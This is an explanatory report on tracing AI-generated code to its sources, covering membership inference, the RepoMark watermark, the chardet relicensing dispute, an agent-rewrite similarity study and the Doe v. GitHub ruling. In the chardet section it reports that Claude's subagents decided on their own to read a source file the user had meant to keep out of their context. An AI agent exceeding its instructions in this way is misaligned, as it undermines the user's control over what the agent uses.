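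### Testing whether a model trained on a repository

Some authors want to know whether a company trained a model on their code, even if the model's output doesn't resemble it. A membership inference test estimates this from the model's loss on a file, which tends to be lower if the file was in the training data.

Code makes this harder because much of it is predictable. After `for row in rows`, Python requires a colon, and any model will predict it. In *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled 47 such rules and built a test called SynPrune. It ignores the tokens the rules determine, about 38% of the total, and averages the loss over the rest, such as names and calculations.

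SynPrune tests whether a function was in a model's training data. In a trial on four models from 2021 to 2023, with 1,000 Python functions from their training data and 1,000 written after their release, it had about a 60% chance of ranking a random training function above a random new one. Guessing would give 50%. It also missed between 66% and 87% of the training functions longer than 55 tokens, which are the ones an author would care about most.

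Even 60% may be too high. The new functions were almost twice as long on average as the old ones and came from later years, so a test could separate the two groups without detecting any training. The simplest test, which uses the loss on every token, scored between 33% and 44%. Scores that far below 50% mean that the new functions were generally easier for the models to predict, perhaps because a longer function gives more context. Reversing that test's answers would have scored 56% to 67%, about as good as SynPrune. These results can't support an accusation against any developer.

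Authors can get much stronger evidence if they prepare before they publish. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RepoMark*, propose planting marks in the code:

1. The author's software picks a variable whose name is hard to guess and finds 100 names that a code model considers about equally likely in that place.
2. It picks one of the 100 at random, publishes the code with that name, and keeps a private record of where the mark is and what the name was before.
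3. After a company releases a model, an auditor measures the model's loss on all 100 names and ranks the published one, with 1 for the lowest loss.
4. The auditor adds up the ranks of all the marks in the repository.

If the model never trained on the repository, each mark's rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, because the mark was chosen at random. The ranks of ten marks would then add up to about 505 on average, and the total would be below about 355 only 5% of the time. A much lower total is strong evidence of training. The auditor doesn't need to know anything else about the model or compare it with another one.

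In experiments with three small code models, RepoMark detected 92% to 99% of the marked repositories in one dataset when the false alarm rate was capped at 5%. With the same dataset and false alarm rate, the best membership inference test detected 19% on the only model used for the comparison. RepoMark detected 74% of repositories with only ten files. When the researchers renamed variables throughout the training data, as a company might to avoid detection, RepoMark still detected at least 66%, and the model became worse at programming.

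The models trained for two passes over datasets of at most about 410,000 repositories. A commercial model trains on far more text, so each mark would probably leave a fainter trace. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities for each name, which commercial services usually don't reveal, although a court could order a company to provide them. The method doesn't work for code that is already public without marks.

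The marks can also harm the code. In one of the researchers' examples, the variable `inv` becomes `patch`, while the comment beside it still refers to inventory. In another, `task` becomes `thread` in a class that defines a database table for Django. Django uses that name for the column, so any other file that refers to `task` would stop working. The method is supposed to rename only local variables, which code outside the function cannot refer to, but `task` is not a local variable.

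A positive result from RepoMark shows that the model probably trained on the marked code, perhaps through a fork that kept the names. It doesn't show that any particular answer draws on that code. A trace shows that an answer resembles a file, but the model may have learned the code elsewhere. An author who wants credit for a specific output would ideally have both kinds of evidence.

### The records behind a credit

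Once a search has found a file, crediting its authors depends on what the corpus records about the file. The Stack v2 has unusually good records. It comes from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and gives each file a permanent identifier, its repository's name, the dates of its commits and the licences that a scanning program detected. Gurioli and colleagues note that this is enough to trace a snippet to its commits and so to its authors.

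A commit records who added code to a repository, who may not be the person who wrote it. If someone pastes the `shipping_cost` function into their own project and deletes the comment at the top, the commit history lists that person as the author. The project's licence then appears to cover the function. If the original was under the GPL and the project is under MIT, a filter that checks the project's licence will accept the function as permissive, and a tracing tool will return the wrong author and licence. Commit dates help, because the earliest copy is more likely to be the original, but someone may have uploaded an old program to a new repository years after writing it.

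CodeGenLink found a licence for only 44% of its links, mainly because the others tended to lead to blogs and tutorials. Of the 240 licences it found, 17 were wrong, often because the licence covered the web page's text, not the code on it. An error rate of 7% is tolerable for a warning that a programmer will check, but too high for a notice that software adds automatically.

Opt-out lists, which let authors ask a dataset's developers to leave out their repositories, have a related problem. They remove the repositories an author controls but not the copies in other people's projects, which could make credit less accurate. If A. Author opts out and a fork without the copyright line stays in the corpus, a model can still learn the function, but a search of the corpus will find only the fork. Opting out also doesn't affect models already trained on the code. Dataset developers could reduce the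 problem with copies by searching for copies of each excluded file, a task well suited to winnowing, and by keeping the original's details in the index after removing its text from the training set.

### From a match to a name

Tracing copied text is now practical. If the training data can be searched, half a dozen distinctive lines are usually enough to find a matching file, even if the model has changed the names. Finding the first author among the copies takes more work, but dates and copyright notices often make it possible. For closed models, a search of public code can find the same file, but the match doesn't show that the model trained on it.

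Program logic can be traced only in some cases, and no system described here is designed to do it. One approach is to look for distinctive constants. `parcel_fee` has to contain 4.20, 5.75, 11.30 and 8.50 to charge the same prices as `shipping_cost`, and few other files would contain all four. Searching for such numbers could produce a short list of candidates, and an agent could then run each one to see whether it behaves the same way, as Meeus and colleagues did. This wouldn't work for rules without unusual values, and it could still lead to a student's homework rather than the textbook that set the exercise.

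A general method can rarely be traced to one person. A search for table lookup would return millions of files, ranked by how closely their wording matched the search. Influence analysis instead ranks files by their estimated effect on the answer, but its rankings are too unreliable to decide who gets credit. Some methods do have a known inventor. An assistant that uses Volker Strassen's way of multiplying matrices, for example, could easily mention him. It would get his name from books and articles about the method, though, since the repositories that contain the code mostly belong to other people.

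## Rewriting open-source projects with AI agents

Sometimes the source is known because the user names it. A user can ask a coding agent to rewrite an entire program in new code that does the same job, and may then want to publish the result under a different licence. The best-known dispute over this concerns chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses. The same byte can mean Ä in one encoding and Д in another, so a program that picks the wrong encoding displays gibberish.

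### The chardet dispute

Mark Pilgrim released chardet, a Python version of Mozilla's encoding detector, in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a milder copyleft licence. Programs with other licences may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a changed version of the library itself must keep it under the LGPL.

Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, the modules that come with every copy of Python, but its licence, the LGPL, ruled that out. Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

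On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, a complete rewrite under the MIT licence that he had made in five days with Anthropic's Claude. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, he explains that he began with a list of requirements, including that the new version must not be based on GPL or LGPL code. Claude then wrote the code in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the old source. The new version has the same name and offers other programs the same functions, but it is 41 times as fast.

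Two days later Pilgrim returned to object. He argued that the LGPL requires modified versions to keep the licence, that the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a code generator gave them no extra rights. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes Blanchard's reply. Blanchard admitted that he had known the old code for over a decade, but he called the strict separation of a clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself", the end being independent code. As evidence that the new code was independent, he reported that the plagiarism detector JPlag found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one.

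### What the similarity score measured

JPlag, which ignores names, comments and layout, looks for runs of tokens that occur in both programs, by default at least 12 tokens long for Python, and counts the tokens that these runs cover. If the runs cover *m* tokens in two programs with *a* and *b* tokens, then

average similarity = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

maximum similarity = *m* / (the smaller of *a* and *b*)

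Suppose an original has 8,000 tokens, a rewrite has 2,000, and they share 600. The average similarity is 12% and the maximum is 30%.

In Blanchard's later, more detailed comparison, the new chardet had an average similarity of 0.04% to version 6.0.0 and a maximum of 1.30%. JPlag found three matches totaling 47 tokens. One pairs two blocks of import statements that import different things, and another pairs the usual lines for reading command-line options. The third pairs a list of language codes with a series of true-or-false settings, which share only their syntax.

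The average similarity would be misleading by itself. Version 6.0.0 kept the detection code of 5.2.0 and added about 250,000 lines of generated language data, so the average similarity between the two is only 3.3%. But the maximum is 80%, and Blanchard agrees that 6.0.0 derives from 5.2.0.

A low maximum similarity score also has limits, because it measures only text. Corbet points out that if a language model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a detector would find little similarity, yet most people would agree that the translation derives from the original.

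Blanchard therefore also compared the designs. The old versions ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each reading the text byte by byte and keeping its own running confidence score. The new version has 12 steps, which either identify the encoding or narrow the list of candidates, and it scores pairs of bytes by a different formula. This comparison is better evidence than JPlag's score because it concerns how the program works. Detectors developed independently of chardet, including Google's, also rule out impossible encodings and then score the rest by letter frequencies. Blanchard takes this as a sign that the techniques he kept are general methods.

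### What Claude had seen

Claude did consult some of the old code. Willison noticed that the published plan for the rewrite referred to `charsets.py`, a file that lists encodings and their properties. Blanchard later reviewed the transcripts of his sessions and published a log of four occasions when Claude had consulted the old code.

Blanchard had asked for the information himself on three of them. Claude took the historical period of each encoding from `charsets.py`, used two more files to prepare training data, and checked which options the old functions accepted. Blanchard had written almost all of the code in the first three files, so he could license it as he liked.

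On the fourth, more awkward occasion, Claude's subagents, helper agents that it starts for smaller jobs, decided on their own to read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, the file that coordinated detection in version 6.0.0. Git, the tool that records changes to code, attributes 510 of those lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim, but the file also contains design patterns that came from Mozilla. Claude needed the file to make the new version accept old options, and it reused a threshold of 0.20 and a table of encoding names. The detection engine was already finished by then, so this reading is unlikely to have shaped the main part of the program.

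Claude had very probably also seen chardet in training. Blanchard asked it to describe the library's internal design from memory. It explained how the detectors worked and combined their results, but it left out several of them, got a formula wrong and made up names for three values that are unnamed in the source. Some of this knowledge could have come from Mozilla's published description of the method. Either way, the model described program logic, which JPlag is poorly suited to detect.

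### Clean rooms and trained models

A clean-room rewrite separates the people who read the old code from the people who write the new code:

1. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does.
2. A second team, which has never read the source, writes a new program from the specification alone.
3. Both teams keep records, so that they can later show what the second team received.

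Compaq used two teams in this way in 1982 to copy the behaviour of the IBM PC's built-in software. A US appeals court also accepted a rewrite of this kind in *Computer Associates v. Altai*.

The separation prevents the second team from copying the original code's text, but not its logic. To replace `shipping_cost` with a program that calculates the same prices, the first team would have to include 4.20, 5.75, 11.30, 8.50 and the 20-kilogram limit in the specification. The second team might then write something like `parcel_fee`. Its members could not have copied A. Author's lines, but their program would reproduce all of the logic, as intended.

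When a language model acts as the second team, it may already have been trained on the original code. Starting with an empty repository keeps the old files out of the model's context, the text it works from, but doesn't remove what it learned from them in training. An instruction not to copy can't remove that either, and Blanchard concedes that such an instruction reduces the risk without eliminating it. In the E2E-SWE tests, some agents reproduced much of the original text even though they were working from a specification.

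But exposure doesn't prove copying either. Programmers who have read a lot of code still write original programs, and a model that has seen billions of files will have seen something relevant to almost any task. If exposure alone proved copying, nobody could use a model trained on public code to write anything that public code already does. By Pilgrim's reasoning, Blanchard's years of volunteer work would also bar him from ever writing another encoding detector.

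Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and the LGPL, said that as far as he knew, no one had "identified persistence of copyrightable expressive material" from the old versions, and he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL. Meeker, a lawyer, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that this is probably the right view of the copyright question. She also suggests that an AI model can help by separating the person who knows the old code from the new program. That seems too generous, because the model has probably trained on the old code too.

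Fontana's position is reasonable given what people have checked so far. But anyone looking for surviving material would have to search for shared logic, which is slow, so finding none in the first weeks is weak evidence that none survives. The best test would be to give Blanchard's requirements to a reference model that had never trained on chardet, but nobody is likely to train one for a single library.

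*Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a project that avoids part of the problem. ArtCraft is a set of open-source programs modelled on seven of Adobe's creative applications. The developer Brandon Thomas reportedly made them with Claude Opus 5.5, using public specifications and observations of how Adobe's software behaves. Adobe's code is proprietary, so a model is much less likely to have trained on it than on a library that anyone can download. Guadamuz cautions that it is still unclear how much of the code Claude wrote.

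### After the release

On 24 March 2026 Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with the more permissive 0BSD and extended the change to all earlier 7.x releases, according to chardet's *Changelog* (2026). Fontana had questioned the use of the MIT licence on code that an AI system wrote, because such code may have no copyright for anyone to license. The switch avoids that question, and people who reuse chardet 7 no longer have to credit anybody. The changelog still names Pilgrim as the author of the first release. Development has continued, and some later entries credit "Dan Blanchard via Claude".

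Others have been cautious. Beasley (2026), who packages chardet for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote that he could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while but expected more cases like this one. Fontana replied that Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, faced the same issue in at least one other project. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends copyleft licences, posted as bkuhn that he was leading an analysis of the case that would take a long time, and he advised commercial users of chardet to call their lawyers in the meantime.

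Much of the anger was about the name. Corbet thought a new library called "detectchar" with the same functions would have caused much less fuss. Blanchard replied to such criticism that chardet has 130 million downloads a month, and that many of its users would never have switched to a new package. This is a fair practical reason, but keeping the name weakens his claim to independence in the eyes of people who value credit, because the new program inherits the reputation and users that the old one earned, including under Pilgrim.

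The case also matters beyond chardet. Armin Ronacher argues that copyleft has always relied on the effort of rewriting a program as well as on copyright, since that effort used to be too much for most people who disliked the licence. Some projects have already reacted to rewriting becoming easier. Asahi Linux, for example, moved from the MIT licence to the GPL in November 2026, as Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports. Meeker doubts that rewriting a program only to escape its licence will often be worthwhile, because someone has to maintain the new version and persuade others to trust it.

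### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

Moumoula and colleagues tested what can be concluded from a low JPlag score. They gave coding agents the complete source of copyleft projects, had the agents rewrite them, and measured the similarity of the results. The agents had access to the originals, so any low score in this experiment shows that a low score doesn't rule out access.

The researchers chose six popular Python projects from GitHub, with between about 900 and 10,000 lines of code. Five were under the AGPL, a version of the GPL that also covers software offered over a network, and one was under the GPL. They ran the agents through GitHub Copilot and used three prompts:

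- The *layout-preserving* prompt asked for a line-by-line rewrite with new names in the same files.
- The *paradigm-shift* prompt also asked for a different style of programming.
- The *ground-up* prompt asked for a new architecture, with the files organised however the agent liked.

None of the prompts mentioned avoiding a licence. An operator pasted them in, told the agent to continue if it stopped early, and never edited the code.

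To check that a rewrite still worked, the researchers wrote five or six tests for each project. Each test ran the original and the rewrite on the same input and compared the results. For a face-swapping program, for example, the rewrite's image had to be close enough to the original's and different enough from the input photo. If a test failed, the agent tried to repair its code. It could read the original while doing so, but was not allowed to copy the original's modules or run the original from the rewrite.

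The first 15 runs combined five models with the three prompts on Deep-Live-Cam, the face-swapping program. All 15 rewrites eventually passed the harness, 14 of them after repairs. The typical rewrite took 18 minutes and the typical repair 15. The median of JPlag's average similarity scores was 64% with the layout-preserving prompt, 51% with the paradigm-shift prompt and 22% with the ground-up prompt. The researchers describe these scores as the mean of the two programs' shares, but some are less than half the larger share, which is possible only with the pooled formula given above.

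The effect of each prompt varied unpredictably between models. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 99.5% with the layout-preserving prompt, so it had done little more than rename things. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 8% and 22% with all three prompts. GPT-5.4 mini got its highest score, 75%, with the ground-up prompt because it left old files next to the new ones.

### How much the scores varied

The main experiment used only the ground-up prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus each rewrote all six projects three times, for a total of 54 rewrites.

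| Project | Lowest similarity | Median | Highest | Below 25% | Passed the harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Algo (private network set-up) | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| AgenticSeek (local AI agent) | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| ChatTTS (speech generation) | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
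| PDFMathTranslate (translation of papers) | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Heretic (removal of a model's refusals) | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the harness. The researchers chose the 25% line themselves because there is no agreed threshold for copying in whole repositories. Rewrites of unrelated projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their originals.

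The same model, given the same prompt and project, could produce very different scores. Claude's three rewrites of Algo scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance in the scores, the choice of project for 14%, and the choice of model for 0.1%. The rest came from particular pairings of the two. In 7 of the 18 combinations of model and project, some of the three runs scored above the 25% line and others below it.

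Anyone who wants a low score can therefore run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring result. In each of the 18 combinations, the lowest score from three runs was at most 17.2%. A reader who sees only the published score can't tell how many runs came before it.

No rewrite in the study scored as low as chardet 7, however. The lowest average score was 1.8%, and since the maximum can't be below the average, every rewrite had a higher maximum than chardet's 1.3%. This fits Blanchard's account, in which Claude wrote the detection engine without the old files in its context. The support is weak because five of the study's six projects, unlike chardet, are applications built on machine-learning libraries, and two programs that call the same libraries are likely to share some code patterns. Moumoula and colleagues say that results may differ for a project like chardet, whose value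 lies in its own algorithms.

### Whether other traces remain

Since JPlag misses deep rewrites, the researchers looked for traces that might survive them. For each original, they listed the external libraries it imports and distinctive details such as unusual strings, numbers, function names and settings. They counted how many of these also appeared in each rewrite.

The rewrites contained 54% of their original's imports and 48% of its distinctive details, while unrelated projects contained 10% and 13%. At first these traces looked like promising evidence of copying, and an auditor could easily have taken them as proof.

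The researchers then compared the rewrites with six control programs. One researcher had written a new version of each project from a description of its capabilities and the harness, using different names and a different layout. The controls and the rewrites both contained 54% of the originals' imports. Of a larger set of distinctive details, the controls contained 50% and the rewrites 45%. A randomly chosen rewrite would contain more of the original's details than a randomly chosen control about 40% of the time, and more of its imports 45% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

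The likely reason is that the task determines most of these details. Any face-swapping program in Python will probably import OpenCV to handle images and InsightFace to find faces, and will refer to the same public models in its settings. An agent asked for a new architecture may even choose names less like the original's than a person following the field's conventions would. Blanchard makes the same argument about chardet, whose old and new versions share a table of equivalent encodings and the substitutes for certain characters. He says any encoding library would need these because they are facts about the encodings.

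The controls are the weakest part of the study, as Moumoula and colleagues acknowledge. The person who wrote them had already read all six originals, so they don't meet the clean-room standard they were meant to represent. Some of the details they share with the originals could come from that person's memory and not from the task. The same person also extended the controls after the researchers had seen the first results. Before the extension, the rewrites of Deep-Live-Cam contained more of the original's details than its control did, and afterwards they contained slightly fewer. With only six controls, the 40% figure is also very uncertain, and the true value could be anywhere from about 15% to 67%.

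The project Algo does not fit the general result. Its rewrites contained 49% of the original's details, while its control contained only 18%. The control left out part of the program, but the gap remained when the researchers compared only the part that both versions covered. Traces of copying may therefore survive in some projects, and researchers might find them more often by checking better-chosen details.

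The harness's tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the originals, so a rewrite that passed may still have lacked features that real users need. Of the six failed attempts on ChatTTS, three passed one test out of five and three passed none. The study also did not include agents that worked from a specification without the original. Such runs would show how much of an agent's score depends on the original files and how much on its training.

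These weaknesses affect the result about traces more than the result about low scores, which needs no controls. A high score is still good evidence of copied text, but a low score is compatible with both copying and independent work. Shared libraries, constants and settings prove little until someone has ruled out that they came from the task itself. Moumoula and colleagues conclude that records of how someone made a program are more useful than measurements of the finished program.

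Blanchard has done unusually well by that standard. He published every session, including the one in which Claude read the file he had wanted to keep from it. But session logs begin with the first prompt, so they can't show what a model retained from training.

### Splitting the work between two models

One way to restore the separation is to use two models with different training data. In *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, Hanmongkolchai (2025) proposed that a strong model write instructions, like the first team in a clean room, and that a weaker model trained on code with suitable licences act as the second team and write the program.

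He tested the idea on CanItEdit, a set of 105 tasks in which a model has to change an existing Python program. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the task and the code and added comments explaining what to change. A second model then received the commented code and made the changes. Each model tested in this second role tried every task 20 times, with a detailed version of the request and with a short one. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests.

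| Model that wrote the code | Detailed request, alone | Detailed request, with Gemini's comments | Short request, alone | Short request, with Gemini's comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma | 9% | 21% | 8% | 17% |
| StarCoder2 Instruct | 35% | 42% | 26% | 35% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 69% | 50% | 55% |

Gemini alone passed 58% with the detailed request and 54% with the short one. Phi-4 with Gemini's comments therefore did better than either model alone. However, Phi-4 was slightly less likely to succeed at least once in 20 attempts when it had the comments. All 20 attempts at a task used the same comments, so a mistake in them could spoil every attempt.

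Comma trained on the openly licensed Common Pile, the cleanest training data of any of the models. It gained the most in relative terms but still failed about four attempts in five with help. StarCoder2's training data includes unlicensed code, and Microsoft has not disclosed the sources for Phi-4, so using either would do little to support a claim of independence.

Even a much better model trained on Comma's data would leave the problems of any licence-filtered corpus. The duty to credit authors remains, and the filter lets through copyleft code that someone has republished under the wrong licence.

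The other problem is that the strong model may have memorised the original code. If Gemini had memorised A. Author's prices, it could write a comment telling the second model to charge 11.30 per kilogram for the islands. The second model would write its own text but still reproduce A. Author's logic. Hanmongkolchai does not claim that his method meets every legal requirement of a human clean room. He tested small edits rather than complete rewrites, and he measured whether the code worked without checking whether it resembled existing programs.

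## What courts and licences say about credit

Tim Davis and other programmers objected to Copilot in the autumn of 2022. That November a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, and on 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled against them. The ruling concerns one claim under one statute, so it doesn't settle whether training on open-source code is lawful or whether a model's output can break a licence.

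### The claim in Doe v. GitHub

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026), writing for a three-judge panel, describes a complaint by programmers who had published code on GitHub under various open-source licences. They alleged that Copilot had trained on every public repository on the site and sometimes produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without the notices and licence terms. The Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), an earlier order in the case, describes one of their examples. Given the first few lines of a program published under the GPL, Copilot produced output that matched the original except for a few differences in wording.

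The programmers sued under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), not for ordinary copyright infringement. They relied on this section because US law gives authors no general right to be credited, except for certain works of visual art. Section 1202(b) forbids people to intentionally remove or alter copyright management information, meaning the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work. It also forbids them to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed this information. Both rules apply only if the person knows or should know that the act will help or hide infringement.

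A successful plaintiff can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proving a loss, so the total could be very large for a tool that millions of people use. Bersh (2026), in a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that courts have applied the intent condition so loosely that it hardly limits liability, and proposes holding language model developers liable only for outputs that exactly match the training data.

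The trial judge, Jon Tigar, had applied a similar rule. He dismissed the claim because none of the examples was an identical copy, then let the programmers appeal immediately on whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy.

### Why the claim failed

US federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or face a substantial risk of one. The companies argued that the programmers had shown only a possibility that Copilot would reproduce their code. The panel found that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk, which was enough for them to sue.

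The programmers lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". The panel held that they had to allege that someone took the information off a copy of an existing work. The judges found that, by the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, so there was nothing to remove. The decision did not rest on small differences in wording, and the companies conceded on appeal that a copy need not be identical.

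A programmer who downloads A. Author's `shipping_cost`, deletes the copyright line and publishes the rest has removed that line. If Copilot writes the same function token by token, its output never had a copyright line, and the lack of one does not by itself violate section 1202(b), even if every other character matches. Bersh's identical-copy rule would therefore be better for A. Author here than the rule the court chose.

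*Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported the companies in court, acknowledges that under the ruling a close resemblance can still help to show that someone removed a notice. The Ninth Circuit had allowed such an inference in *Friedman v. Live Nation*, an earlier case about photographs. Nobody had direct proof of how the defendant obtained the pictures, but exact copies without the photographer's notices suggested that someone had removed the notices. The programmers' complaint left less to infer because it described Copilot as a system that predicts the most likely continuation.

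*Appellants' Reply Brief* (Saveri, Young and colleagues, 2025) makes the programmers' best argument, which is that the companies started with files that had notices and ended with a product that reproduced the code without them. The notices must therefore have been removed, either before training or when Copilot produced its answer, and the brief contends that it makes no difference which. A thief who steals a book, tears out the copyright page and the last chapter, and sells the rest has removed the copyright information, even though his copy is also incomplete. The brief adds that Copilot repeated one programmer's comments, and that this shows the companies had copied the whole file.

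The companies replied that Copilot writes new content that may resemble existing code, and that leaving out a credit is not the same as removing one. They warned that otherwise someone who wrote *Twilight* fan fiction without naming the novelist could owe damages. Saveri and colleagues accept that the fan fiction writer would not be liable, but say that someone who obtained the novelist's manuscript, deleted the title page and rewrote the story would be.

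The book example fits a company that deletes notices from its training files. It fits Copilot's output badly, because a model generates code without a source file in front of it from which to remove a notice. The missing notices also have an innocent explanation. Salerno and colleagues found that further training on other files can stop a model from reproducing most of the licence texts it had memorised, even though nobody has deleted a notice. The complaint alleged that early versions of Copilot sometimes produced notices and later ones did not. Either deliberate removal or further training would explain that change.

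The panel never ruled on whether the companies had stripped notices from the files before training. It held that the programmers had forfeited this "input" argument because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not made it clear enough to the court that they wanted to pursue it. Saveri and colleagues had pointed, without success, to passages in the complaint that made the accusation. Another author could still bring the argument with evidence about how a company prepares its data, but fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent, is a further obstacle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books, a judge let a claim of this kind proceed in March 2025 but rejected it in June. He had found the training to be fair use, so there was no infringement for the removal of notices to hide.

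### After the ruling

Programmers had interests on both sides of the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had supported the companies, and Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the outcome a win for internet users and programmers. The foundation worried that a broad reading of section 1202 would create a new source of liability for anyone who writes something similar to an existing work.

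Other AI companies have started to use the decision. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited it a day after the ruling, against music publishers who have brought a DMCA claim over song lyrics. A hearing on both sides' motions was due on 21 October.

The programmers had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. They have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take it, unless an extension or a rehearing petition has moved that date. They also still have two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal. Those claims don't depend on whether anyone removed a notice, because a copy without the notice can breach a licence that requires it.

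### Licences and the copying of text

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, another appeals court, held that an author can enforce an open-source licence's attribution terms through copyright as well as contract. The licence allowed copying only on those terms, so someone who ignored them had no permission to copy. But such terms bind only those who need permission, so it is important to consider separately the copies a developer makes for training, the finished weights and the model's output.

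Copying code to train a model may not require permission. In June 2025, two judges in California found in *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use. The Supreme Court had found fair use in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) even though Google copied about 11,500 lines of code word for word, mostly the declarations that let programmers call Java's built-in functions. If training on `shipping_cost` is fair use, the MIT licence's condition does not apply to that training. Neither book case concerned a model that gave its users substantial parts of the books, so the rulings offer little guidance on output.

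The MIT licence requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software", which could include a model's weights if they count as a copy. The US statute defines a copy as an object that holds a work in a form from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. By that definition, weights that reliably produce `shipping_cost` from a short prompt could be a copy of it, but weights that only became slightly better at Python because of it could not. Judging by the low rates Salerno and colleagues found, most code that appears once in the training data would not make the weights a copy, though widely copied code might.

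Even if a model's weights contain copies of code, a company that keeps the weights on its own servers doesn't distribute them. Under the GPL, letting people use a program over a network without transferring a copy does not count as conveying it. Developers who publish their weights for download face more legal risk. If the weights contain copies, they would have to include the notice for every memorised file, and nobody has a complete list of those files.

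The GPL's copyleft condition covers any work "based on" the program, which the licence defines by reference to what copyright law controls. The Ninth Circuit's approach to software makes it difficult to argue that a model trained on GPL code is based on that code and must carry the GPL too. Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing* explains that in a dispute between Oracle and Rimini, a support company, the court held that a program does not become a derivative work merely by working with another program. Even software that runs only with someone else's product need not infringe if it incorporates none of that product. So a model shouldn't have to carry the GPL just because it would be worse without GPL code; it would have to contain some of that code.

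If it did, the developer could hardly comply. Some programs are available only under version 2 of the GPL, which the Free Software Foundation considers incompatible with version 3. A model that contained code under both versions could not be distributed under either licence without breaking the other. A court would more plausibly order the developer to pay, or to stop the model from reproducing the passages.

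The licences apply most clearly to output. If Copilot returns all of `shipping_cost` and the user publishes it, the user has distributed a copy without its notice. The user can be liable even without having seen the notice, because ordinary infringement doesn't require intent. But the licence matters only if copyright protects the copied part. Copyright probably doesn't protect FizzBuzz, or six lines that any competent programmer would write in much the same way. It is also unsettled whether the AI company shares the responsibility. In the lyrics case, Anthropic argues that its users cause any copying in the output.

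### Program logic and the Altai test

Courts have long known that people can copy a program without copying its lines. *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) gave them a method for such cases. A programmer whom Altai had hired from its rival Computer Associates brought source code with him and copied it into about 30% of an Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they had eight programmers who had not worked on that version rewrite the copied parts without his involvement. Altai paid damages for the first version. The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, used three steps to decide whether the rewrite still infringed.

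1. **Abstract.** The court describes the program at several levels, from the lines of code up to its overall purpose.
2. **Filter.** At each level it sets aside whatever copyright does not protect, including ideas, choices that efficiency dictates, choices that outside factors such as hardware or industry practice dictate, and material that anyone may use.
3. **Compare.** It asks whether the defendant copied what is left and how important the copied part is to the original program as a whole.

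Applied to `shipping_cost`, the filter might work like this:

| Part of the function | Does it survive? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charging by weight and zone, with a surcharge for heavy parcels | No | This is the idea of the function |
| Looking up the rate in a table | No | It is a standard, efficient technique |
| Rounding to two decimal places | No | The currency requires it |
| The four prices and the 20-kilogram limit | Doubtful | They are A. Author's decisions, but they also set how the function operates |
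| The particular wording, names and order of the lines | Partly | A. Author had choices, though most of the names are ordinary |

`parcel_fee` contains almost nothing from the last row, so the two versions share only the numbers. If the numbers are excluded from the comparison, nothing is left to compare, and A. Author has no claim.

The numbers are the hardest part, and a court could reasonably decide either way. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), the Ninth Circuit protected the wholesale coin prices in a price guide because the guide's publisher had used judgement to estimate them. The textbook authors who made up Sofia's commission rates also used some judgement, and a complete table of twelve invented rates is more likely to be protected than any single rate. But a program that applies those rates won't work correctly with different ones, which makes the table look like part of a method of operation,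 and copyright doesn't protect those.

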